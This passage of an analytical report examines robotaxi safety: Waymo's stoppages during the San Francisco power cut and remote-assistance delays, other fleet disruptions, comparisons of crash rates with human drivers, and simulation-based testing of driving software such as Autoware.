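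A small slowdown in answering makes the queue much worse. If confusing jams lengthen each answer from 30 seconds to 45, the queue levels off at 333 cars and a wait of 25 minutes. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests might also have lengthened the delays. He noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, which makes the order of the answers matter, because a blocked car that gets permission to go still can't move until the car ahead does.

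In the invented example, either five more assistants or a third fewer requests would stop the backlog from growing. Waymo can now mark a region as having no power, so that cars there send fewer requests, and an alert warns its staff when requests about dead traffic signals rise sharply. The company told the city's Board of Supervisors in March 2026 that it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers.

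Cutting requests is probably the better remedy, because the benefit grows with the number of cars in the area. But cars then cross more junctions without a human check. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without that check, according to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). This is reasonable when a whole district has lost power, since a signal that looks dead there almost certainly is. A car is more likely to be wrong about a single signal that looks dead on an ordinary day.

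### Faults in the car, the link and the staffing

The fault in the car was a rule that let it wait at a junction for an answer that might take many minutes. Waymo could have set a time limit, after which the car would clear the junction and park. Smith writes that a car arguably belongs at Level 3 if it simply pauses in a live lane until a person helps it, where a human driver would not. Smith also wants SAE's standard to set a minimum for how safe a minimal risk condition must be.

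No published evidence shows that the data link to the cars failed. Smith raised the possibility, but Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. The telephone line for first responders failed in practice. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency management director, told supervisors that the staff had called the line 31 times and that one of them had spent 53 minutes on hold.

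Waymo also had too few people available to handle the surge in the cars' requests and telephone calls. Cummings told Reuters, in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), that the federal government should make companies keep backup remote operations for such failures. Extra assistants would help with a surge of requests, but they could not reach the cars if an earthquake cut the mobile network. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact. Koopman told Reuters that after the December failure, regulators should demand proof that the company can handle an earthquake.

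The stoppage was very likely preventable. In 2024, Koopman and Widen had named a power cut that disables traffic signals as a threat to whole fleets, and Waymo knew from smaller power cuts that its cars sent requests for help at dark signals. Three days after the stoppage, it was already sending its cars an update with information about regional power cuts. In Waymo's defence, the cars had operated well all afternoon, so suspending the service at noon would have seemed needless. By 3 pm, however, Waymo's own buildings were dark, and it could have started reducing the number of cars in the affected area.

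### Blocked fire engines and ambulances

At 5:46 pm on the day of the power cut, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that one of its cars was preventing a fire engine from reaching a fire on Grant Avenue. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked crews on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. There is less evidence about the effect on police work, though officers did have to direct traffic by hand at dark junctions.

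In January, Waymo told state regulators of only a "small number of instances" of obstruction, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Its later filing mentions only the two cars that first responders moved. That count would miss a car that held up a fire engine and then drove away. The city's figure of 40 minutes may include some delay from other traffic, since the whole district was jammed.

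A single car can also obstruct an emergency response, as when a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026. Firefighters can phone the company to have a stalled car moved, but San Francisco's deputy fire chief, Patrick Rabbitt, said they cannot always get through and remote staff cannot always move the car. A mass stoppage makes both problems worse because remote staff have to deal with many cars and the emergency services at the same time.

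### Wuhan, the fireworks and the November storm

Baidu's Apollo Go cars began stopping in Wuhan at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026. Cars halted on overpasses and elevated roads, and some passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026) in Fortune. Police suspected a system failure, which apparently triggered safety stops. They reported no injuries, though Caixin Global (2026) mentions minor collisions.

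Remote support also failed there. A passenger named Lu was stranded in danger in the middle of a ring road, with lorries speeding past on both sides. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, Lu described the emergency call system as useless, and a video showed it repeatedly hanging up. The Republic reported that another car's screen showed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. The calls may have failed because of a broken link or because too few people were answering, and "system failure" is too vague to identify the original fault.

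In another large disruption in San Francisco, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in traffic after a fireworks show on 4 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Some ran out of battery in the jam and blocked the road for hours, Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. Lines of the cars also held up city buses, according to The Frisc.

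Remote advice cannot move a car with a flat battery, so Waymo needed to plan ahead. It could have kept its cars away from the waterfront that evening or sent them to charge earlier. The company had months to prepare for the fireworks but not for the power cut, so this disruption was probably the easier of the two to prevent.

In November Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets*). The flood recall in May had concerned cars that drove into deep water. Stopping at the water's edge is safer for passengers than driving in, but if a storm floods many streets, the operator also has to keep cars from reaching the water.

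### What companies disclose about assistants

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. All seven replied, including Aurora (2026), a developer of driverless lorries, but some gave far more detail than others. The table combines their replies with figures that Markey's staff obtained later.

| Company | Where assistants work | One-way signal delay, in milliseconds | Shifts or training |
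|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | Nine-hour shifts, recertification every six months |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not disclosed | About 7.5 hours of active work a shift |
| Zoox | Several US centres | 333 at worst | Regular tests and audits |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | Structured qualification programme |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 from the car, 80 back | About 60 days of training |
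| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140, 500 at worst | Shifts of 7 hours 45 minutes |
| Aurora | Texas and Pittsburgh | Not disclosed | 12-hour shifts |

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to its paper *Advice, not control* (2026). Not every assistant can handle every type of request. About half are in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one.

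The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the replies, criticises the overseas staffing and the longer signal delay. Licensing may matter when an assistant has to interpret an American road sign, but an extra tenth of a second cannot explain stops of two minutes or more. Signal delay matters much more for Tesla, whose staff can drive a car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort. At that speed, the car travels 1.3 metres before an image delayed by 300 milliseconds reaches the person steering.

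The total time from request to answer, especially on the worst days, is a more useful measure of remote assistance. Waymo gives the average as "a matter of seconds", which could be true over a year despite the delays on the evening of 20 December. Zoox's letter describes making fewer robotaxis available when its assistants are overloaded, which is a sensible precaution.

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its assistants step in. Waymo called the figure a trade secret that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors, and May Mobility objected that companies' figures are not comparable. A common definition would make them comparable. California already has a definition for stops of two minutes or more, and Waymo used it in its filing on the power cut. But counting only those stops leaves out any request that a car resolves sooner.

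On 9 January, Waymo also withheld the number of stoppages during the power cut, claiming it was a trade secret, but released it three weeks later. At the March hearing, the company still would not tell supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have enough staff to respond faster.

### Counting correlated failures

No one publishes a total count of mass stoppages. The Standing General Order covers crashes, so a hundred cars could stall without hitting anything and not appear in the federal data. The public learns of these stoppages mostly when they are large enough to make the news.

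One such event is still enough to show that failures are not independent, because unrelated faults would almost never stop 100 cars in one evening. The event reports also show that cars can share remote assistants as well as software. Waymo's assistants return to a general pool after each request, so a power cut in San Francisco could delay answers to cars in Phoenix that have no fault.

Some very low rates can also be ruled out from the reports. San Francisco had three fleet disruptions in the 11 months from December 2025. The first should be excluded because the 11 months are counted from it. If such disruptions occurred at random once a decade, the chance of two more within 11 months would be about 0.4%. They are evidently more common than that in San Francisco, at least with a fleet of this size, but this calculation can't be used to estimate the rate in other cities.

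Power cuts that a fleet handles well are even harder to count. If power had returned to San Francisco at 4:30 pm on 20 December, Waymo's cars would have handled dark traffic signals for more than four hours, and the public would probably never have heard about it.

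## Crash rates compared with human drivers

Crash records are much more complete than stoppage records. But calculating a crash rate from them requires deciding which reports describe a real crash and finding out how far the cars drove. Teoh and colleagues did this for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers.

### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

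The researchers reduced 1,692 federal reports to 736 crashes, mostly by removing duplicates. General Motors filed its own copy of every Cruise report, and Transdev, the contractor responsible for Waymo's test drivers, did the same for Waymo's supervised cars. The researchers also removed 239 incidents, some for more than one reason: 88 happened off public roads, 107 happened while a person was driving, and 76 were not really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm hitting a car. Two more accounts were too incomplete to judge. The researchers still counted a crash if a supervisor had taken over only to try to avoid it.

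The three researchers then judged whether each remaining crash was police-reportable, as if the car had no expensive sensors and did not carry a well-known company's name. With such sensors, a light knock can easily cause more than $1,000 of damage, the usual threshold for a police report. The researchers always judged a crash reportable if an airbag deployed, but usually not if somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and to be cautious they counted all 159. Of these, 105 involved cars with no human driver, 64 of them Waymo's and 41 Cruise's.

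Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so only Waymo has a rate. Its cars drove 49.957 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024:

64 ÷ 49.957 = 1.28 crashes per million miles.

Human drivers in the same urban areas were involved in police-reported crashes 901,525 times over about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 times per million miles. Both figures exclude freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

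The result depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes people would report. Most of the 372 crashes in the sample involving Waymo's driverless cars were bumps that few human drivers would report, so the researchers left out 308. Counting all 372 would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate, but the comparison would be unfair. For Waymo's true rate to equal the human one, the researchers would have to have wrongly excluded 139 of the 308, or nearly half.

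Their own check suggests a smaller error. Police involvement appears in the federal data for 68% of the crashes they judged reportable and 16% of those they judged not reportable. Adding that 16% back would raise Waymo's rate to about 2.3 per million, still 44% below the human rate.

### Differences between cities

| City | Waymo crashes | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
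|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin result is almost no evidence either way. Two crashes in 555,000 miles are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million. (The institute's press release, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), puts the difference at 4%, apparently because of rounding.)

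The human and Waymo miles are also split differently among the cities. Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles but 10% of Waymo's. If human drivers had driven Waymo's miles in each city at that city's human crash rate, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer, so the difference in city mix hardly affects the comparison.

Of the three cities with more than a handful of crashes, San Francisco has the smallest improvement over human drivers. The comparison there is also the roughest, because the human rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo drove mostly inside the city.

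### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's researchers adjust the human crash rate to the places where the cars drive. Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues did this for 56.7 million driverless miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). They sorted the crashes into eleven types and built the human benchmarks from police reports and state mileage data.

Waymo has since extended the analysis to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its human benchmark, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed and 82% fewer causing any injury. The previous update, which Waymo (2026) published in June, covered 220 million miles, with reductions of 94%, 82% and 82%. The results have stayed steady while the fleet has grown and Waymo has added Atlanta to the comparison.

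The 95% figure is based on very few crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had three, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and lists the case as unknown until it gets the report. If five late reports confirmed serious injuries, the reduction would fall to 86%.

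The figure for all injuries is based on many more crashes, but it depends more on the benchmark. Waymo raises the human rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. Both adjustments are reasonable, but together they are large. The next table compares Waymo's injury rate with its own benchmark and with the unadjusted human rate in Teoh and colleagues' study.

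| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles, to June 2026 | Human rate, Waymo's benchmark | Human rate, Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Waymo's reduction by each benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 71% or 58% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 | 90% or 47% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 | 65% or 50% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 | 84% or 63% |

The lower percentages are biased against Waymo because they compare every injury alleged after a Waymo crash with only the human crashes reported to the police. Even so, Waymo's rate is roughly half the human rate or less in all four cities. The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact figure of 82%.

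The improvement also varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where the benchmark predicts 404. In front-to-rear collisions, they had 88 where it predicts 169, a reduction of only 48%. Although a robotaxi can avoid running into the car ahead, it can often do little about a driver who runs into it from behind. For cyclists, the IIHS sample had three Waymo crashes and no sign of improvement. Waymo's later total of nine injury crashes with cyclists, where the benchmark predicts 65, is much stronger evidence that its cars have fewer of these crashes.

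### Insurance claims

The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo's cars with human drivers by counting liability claims, which people make against the insurer of a vehicle they hold responsible for their loss. This method does not depend on the police. According to Waymo, over about 25 million driverless miles its cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. An earlier study of 3.8 million miles found 76% fewer property claims and no injury claims.

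Liability claims reflect responsibility more closely than crash counts do. If a driver hits a Waymo robotaxi stopped at a red light, the crash adds to Waymo's crash rate but would not normally lead to a successful claim against the company.

The study also compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have more modern safety equipment. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Koopman and Widen had warned that features such as automatic emergency braking could make an ADS's driving look better than it is. If newer equipment explained most of Waymo's advantage, the advantage should have shrunk by far more than two percentage points in this comparison. But Waymo employees helped write the study, so unlike the IIHS study, it is not independent evidence.

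### Comparing crashes without mileage

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) can include operators that do not publish their mileage because it compares types of crashes rather than crash rates. A language model sorted the operators' written accounts into the categories that NHTSA uses for its national sample of police-reported crashes. The full collection has 2,450 incidents up to 2026, but the national sample ends in 2024, so the comparison covers 828.

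Under every definition Jang tried, two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes: single-vehicle crashes and those in which one vehicle turned across another's path, as in a left turn in front of oncoming traffic. The driverless share was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share for single-vehicle crashes and 0.23 to 0.46 times for turning crashes.

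A type of crash can make up a smaller share of the total without happening less often. If human drivers had 100 crashes over some distance, 20 of them while turning, and a driverless fleet had the same 100 crashes plus another 100 rear-end collisions, turning crashes would make up only 10% of the fleet's total, although it was no better at turning. This explanation is unlikely for Waymo, because the IIHS study found that Waymo's total crash rate was also lower. Jang adds that Waymo's 56.7-million-mile paper found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, which fits the same pattern.

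In the more serious rear-end crashes Jang studied, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human-driven cars, the two numbers are equal. Abrupt braking by driverless cars could also produce this low ratio, by causing other drivers to run into them more often. But Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they did human-driven cars. The sample was small and the true difference could be zero, but the result doesn't suggest that Waymo's cars are rear-ended more often.

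### Tows, empty cars and operators' accounts

Jang warns that a tow of the automated car in the federal data does not show that the crash was severe, because operators tow a car whenever it cannot resume driving itself, for instance after a knock has moved a sensor. In 791 crashes a tow truck removed only the automated car, while in 159 it removed the other vehicle. When Jang counted every tow as a sign of severity, backing crashes seemed about ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers, but none remained when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

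Driverless cars sometimes crash with no one aboard to be hurt, which lowers their injury rate. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and in 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger aboard, the figure was 44%. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

The operators also write the accounts themselves. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from Atlanta in October 2026. A pickup truck was driving the wrong way down a one-way street, and its trailer scraped a Waymo car that had stopped for it. Waymo describes the other driver's movements in detail, but blacks out the streets and says of the damage only that its car "sustained damage". The account may be accurate, but Waymo alone chose what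 to include.

In 26 of the crashes Jang examined, the points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the language model's reading of the written account matched in only seven. The model's own errors may explain some of this difference. About 18% of the accounts of crashes in which an airbag deployed also seemed to leave that out. Teoh and colleagues avoided this problem by taking airbag deployments from a separate field in the federal form, but they had to rely on the operators' descriptions for much of their other information.

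### Speed, empty cars and careful drivers

Waymo's cars probably drove on slower streets than the average human driver. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a limit of 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human crashes, although police records didn't list the limit for almost a quarter of the human crashes. Nobody has the mileage figures needed to correct for this directly. Crashes on slow streets are less likely to injure anyone, which lowers Waymo's injury rate. But dense city streets have more crashes per mile, which raises it, and Waymo's adjustment for location accounts for part of the difference.

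Neither study corrects for the time of day or fully corrects for the weather. Waymo can also suspend service when roads flood, while many residents still have to drive. Its crash record therefore partly reflects the company's decisions about when to operate. Including those decisions is fair when judging a robotaxi service, but less fair when judging the software.

The effect of empty cars is easier to estimate. Of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Actual or possible injuries occurred in 15 of the 33 crashes with passengers and six of the 31 without. If all 64 crashes had caused injuries as often as those with passengers, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21. That is 0.58 per million miles, still about two-thirds below the human rate of 1.71 on the same definition. Airbags provide another check because they deploy whether or not anyone is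 in the car, and Waymo's reduction on that measure is also 82%.

Empty cars also add traffic. Waymo argues that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% before it caused a net increase in crashes. This calculation is wrong, and the true threshold is higher for trips that replace human driving. Waymo's injury rate is 18% of the human rate, so its cars could drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injuries rose. But a robotaxi ride that replaces a walk or a train journey replaces no human driving, so all of its crash risk is extra.

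A harder objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare the cars with either how people drive or how well they could drive. Waymo uses a model of a sober, attentive driver in simulation, as it did after the Santa Monica collision. The company has not produced a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

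By a rough calculation, if the safest four-fifths of human driving matched Waymo's 1.28 crashes per million miles, the worst fifth would have to account for about 75% of all human crashes. That is hard to believe, partly because careful drivers also get hit by careless ones. Waymo's cars probably crash less often than most sober drivers too, though the difference is smaller than the 68% for human drivers overall.

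All of these comparisons use Waymo's own mileage figures. The company would have had to triple its true mileage to create the difference in the IIHS study, which seems very unlikely given that it also files mileage with Californian regulators. Missing crashes are a more realistic worry, since Cruise filed a report in 2023 that left out the worst part of an accident. But serious crashes usually also involve police, a hospital or an insurer, so it would be hard to hide many. Teoh and Kidd of the IIHS team also wrote a checklist for this kind of study with several Waymo researchers, so the two groups may share some assumptions.

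### Cruise, Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

One operator's crash rate is a poor guide to another's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco in the early years of their driverless services. Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles, while Cruise had 58.6 in its pilot service and 63.9 in its later commercial one. These rates include minor contacts, so they are not comparable with the figure of 1.28. The distances were short, about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise. But the rates imply about 14 crashes for Waymo and 45 for Cruise over those distances, and chance alone would almost never produce so large a difference.

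Tesla's robotaxi service started after the IIHS sample ended, and the 10 million autonomous miles it has announced may include supervised driving. At the human injury rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes over 10 million miles. With a clear count of Tesla's driverless miles and full crash reports, researchers could therefore already tell whether its cars were much better or much worse than human drivers.

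Zoox had 53 of the 736 crashes in the IIHS sample. Ten of the 53 were police-reportable, but the federal records do not code any of those ten as driverless. Zoox's crash rate cannot be calculated without its mileage. The American order does not cover driving in China, and none of the studies described here includes Baidu, Pony AI or WeRide. Baidu publishes the distance its cars drive, but a fair comparison would also need crash counts based on a fixed definition and the crash rate of human drivers in the same Chinese cities.

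David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the current data system was not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. IIHS researchers want every operator to report its mileage by month and place, separating driverless from supervised driving.

### Deaths and critical injuries

Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in the reports from 2021 to 2024. At least two fatal crashes have involved a Waymo car since then. The table also includes two later crashes that critically injured people.

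| Date and place | What happened | The Waymo car's part |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025, San Francisco | A speeding driver ran into vehicles waiting at a traffic light, and a person in one of them died | It was empty and waiting with the others |
| September 2025, Phoenix area | A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, and another vehicle then hit and killed the rider | The motorcycle hit it from behind |
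| July 2026, Los Angeles | A driver hit a pedestrian, crossed the centre line and hit a Waymo car; the pedestrian was critically injured | The other car hit it after hitting the pedestrian |
| November 2026, Phoenix | A speeding car hit a stopped Waymo car and pushed it into a second one; the speeding driver was in critical condition | Both Waymo cars had stopped at an intersection |

On this evidence, another driver or rider set off all four crashes. The table excludes Uber's 2018 crash because a test operator sat at the wheel, but it is the only fatal crash discussed here in which the automated car itself hit the victim.

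Counting both deaths since 2025, instead of only the motorcyclist's, would raise the upper bound on Waymo's death rate from 1.75 to about 2.3 per 100 million miles. The rate is therefore still very uncertain, and Waymo's cars may not have caused either death. Waymo's total of three serious or fatal crashes up to June 2026 limits how many deaths could have gone uncounted, except in crashes on freeways, crashes outside its five areas and cases still waiting for a police report.

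The two later crashes show how easily other people's driving can change such a small total. In the Los Angeles crash, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, the other car hit the pedestrian before it reached the Waymo car. Waymo classifies a crash by the worst injury in the whole sequence, so this one should count as serious. The Phoenix crash, described in The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*, could count twice, because Waymo's rate counts vehicles and two Waymo cars were in the collision. Together the crashes could raise the total from three to six, although neither account suggests that Waymo's software made a mistake.

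### How a low crash rate fits with repeated faults

Other people's mistakes also cause most of Waymo's less severe crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag deployed. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. In 12, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo car from a different direction, and in another 12 someone ran into a moving one, which leaves six other crashes. The Waymo cars' own mistakes mostly came from excessive caution, especially stopping in the wrong place.

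The worst of those mistakes happened in October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo car onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, although the car was not qualified to drive there. It stopped in the right-hand lane just beyond the entrance ramp. Four vehicles drove around it, but after more than two minutes an SUV trying to pass it hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 metres) onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain.

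Waymo's published comparison would exclude this crash because it omits freeways and counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. Police records of human drivers' crashes follow the same contact rule, so the rule is fair for comparing rates. But it leaves out some of the harm that a badly stopped car can cause, which matters more for robotaxis if stopping in the wrong place is their typical mistake.

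Waymo's low crash rate comes mainly from avoiding common human errors. Its cars do not drive drunk or look at a phone, and at intersections alone they had 389 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark predicts. The same software can have a fault around school buses that barely changes the crash rate, even if Waymo's cars illegally pass buses more often than human drivers do. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child (an invented figure), the 24 passes that Austin had counted by mid-January would add 0.024 expected injury crashes to the fleet's total of about 183.

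Even a fault that injures people can go unnoticed in the injury total if it is rare enough. At 200 million miles a year and its present rate, Waymo would have about 134 injury crashes a year. A new fault that seriously injured one person every 50 million miles would add four. The total varies randomly by about 12 from year to year, so nobody would notice the increase, even though the company might have been able to prevent those four injuries.

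A growing fleet also makes faults more visible, even if the rate per mile stays low. Waymo's cars now drive about four million miles a week, so 0.67 injury crashes per million miles comes to nearly three a week. If the fleet doubles and the rate stays the same, there will be twice as many crash reports, and probably twice as many reports of rule violations.

Most of the faults in Waymo's recent recalls could not have affected its published injury rate. Its cars passed school buses without hitting anyone. The car that drove into floodwater was empty and in San Antonio, outside the five areas in the comparison. The work-zone incidents happened on freeways. The Santa Monica collision should be in the data as one of seven crashes that injured a pedestrian in 271.3 million miles.

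## Tests on tracks and in simulation

On a test track or in a simulator, engineers can repeat a dangerous situation hundreds of times and change one factor at a time, such as the car's speed, which is impossible with a real collision. Volvo, for example, re-ran the Tempe crash with its own emergency braking switched on. Engineers can also look for rare faults that are hard to detect from a low crash rate, without putting the public at risk. The drawback is that someone has to choose which dangers to test and build the test environment.

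### The Michigan tests

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, University of Michigan, 2026) describes two tests that an outside body could run without seeing a developer's code. The competency test works like a driving examination. It covers one skill at a time, such as coping with a car that cuts in, at varying levels of difficulty. For cut-ins, the researchers took 11,701 examples from a public dataset of real traffic and graded the possible cases by how hard the car behind would have to brake. They left out trivial cases and those that would require harder braking than any seen in human drivers, and sampled the hardest of the rest most densely. In the driving test, the car drives whole laps of a simulated town, among other traffic, to estimate how often it crashes.

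In *Part II* (2026), the team applied both tests to Autoware, open-source Level 4 software that many researchers use. Each case in the competency test ran three times, and a single collision meant that Autoware had failed the skill. It passed 6 of the 14 skills. It obeyed traffic lights, for example, and never hit a car that cut in. It failed these eight:

| Skill | Runs | Share ending in a collision |
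|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a marked crossing | 99 | 79% |
| Oncoming car drifting into the lane | 153 | 71% |
| Another car turning left across the path | 297 | 56% |
| Another car merging into a roundabout | 222 | 46% |
| Turning right | 111 | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 120 | 7% |
| Another car turning right | 216 | 3% |
| Turning left without a green arrow | 273 | 3% |

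The pass mark is strict, so seven collisions in 273 left turns count as a failure, as do 78 in 99 pedestrian runs. The pedestrian result is the most striking, because Autoware had no collisions in 150 runs when the pedestrian used a marked crossing. The two sets of runs differed in other ways, so the crossing may not explain the whole gap, but the pattern resembles the effect of the missing rule in Uber's software.

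The researchers also bypassed Autoware's perception program and gave the software the true position of every object. The software still hit those pedestrians, so better sensors would not have helped.

In the driving test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps and crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles. That is about 1,000 times the rate the team uses for human drivers in Michigan, which is 3 crashes per million miles. The ratio is probably somewhat too high, because the simulator records every contact and people do not report every bump, but no plausible correction would account for the whole difference.

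The laps also exposed specific faults. When another car edged into a small roundabout at the wrong moment, Autoware planned a new path and then froze. Its developers fixed this after the team reported it. Autoware also stopped at a green light for a car that was approaching a red one, because its prediction program did not account for traffic signals. The manual already listed this limitation.

These results are not evidence about commercial robotaxis. Liu and colleagues say that Autoware may not match systems such as Waymo's, and the road record suggests that the difference is large. Counting every bump in the federal reports, Waymo's driverless cars had about 7 contacts per million miles through 2024, roughly 1/400 of Autoware's simulated rate. The results do show that an outside tester can find serious faults without access to the code.

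The team also tested a Tesla Model 3 on the university's test track. The car ran version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that Tesla had switched to an end-to-end network for city driving. At 20 mph, the car faced a dummy car turning across its path and a dummy child crossing the road, five times each, and passed all ten tests. A car that failed a quarter of such tests would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time, so the result rules out only a very poor system.

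Neither danger is rare, and the team thinks testers focus too much on rare ones. It cites a study in which more than 90% of crashes involving automated cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

### Making rare dangers frequent

Simulated miles cost little, but dangerous events are as rare in a realistic simulator as in a road test. If a dangerous cut-in occurs once in 10,000 trips and the car under test crashes in a fifth of those cut-ins, it crashes once in 50,000 trips on average, and 1,000 simulated trips have a 98% chance of showing no crash.

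Importance sampling makes the cut-in happen far too often and then corrects for it. Each crash counts only as much as the cut-in's real probability divided by its simulated one:

| | Realistic simulation | Boosted simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trips with the cut-in | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| Expected crashes in 1,000 trips | 0.02 | 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002 |
| Weighted crashes in 1,000 trips | 0.02 | 0.02 |

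Both simulations give the same answer on average, one crash in 50,000 trips. But the boosted one bases it on about 100 crashes, which the realistic one would need five million trips to produce. In general, the estimated crash rate over *n* trips is

(1/*n*) × Σ *Wᵢ Cᵢ*, with *Wᵢ* = *P*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*),

where *Cᵢ* is 1 if trip *i* ends in a crash and 0 if it does not, *P* is the probability of that trip's events in real traffic and *q* is their probability in the boosted simulation. In the Michigan simulator, the weight is a product of many such ratios, one for each moment of the lap. At each critical moment, the program picks the car most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more likely, while the other cars drive normally.

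The program judges which manoeuvres are dangerous by using a model of a human driver in place of the car under test. It therefore doesn't boost situations that a human driver would handle safely but that confuse the software. Suppose the car in the example also crashes once in 100,000 ordinary trips for a reason no human driver would share, which raises its true crash rate by half. Only about 500 of every 1,000 boosted trips are ordinary ones, and the chance of such a crash in those is 0.5%, so the estimate would nearly always be a third too low. If the crash did occur, it would have a weight of about 2 and make the estimate about 67 times the true rate. The method is right on average, but any single estimate could badly misjudge the kind of fault that learned software is most likely to have. The Michigan team did find faults peculiar to Autoware, but those were common enough to turn up in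 3,500 laps.

Setting the weights also requires knowing how often people do dangerous things. In the simulator, each driver sometimes overlooks one of the six nearest vehicles. The researchers adjusted the frequency of such errors until the mix of simulated crashes resembled that in real records. Simulated human drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in reality. The close match is less impressive because the team had tuned the simulator towards real crash frequencies.

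### Waymo's attentive driver

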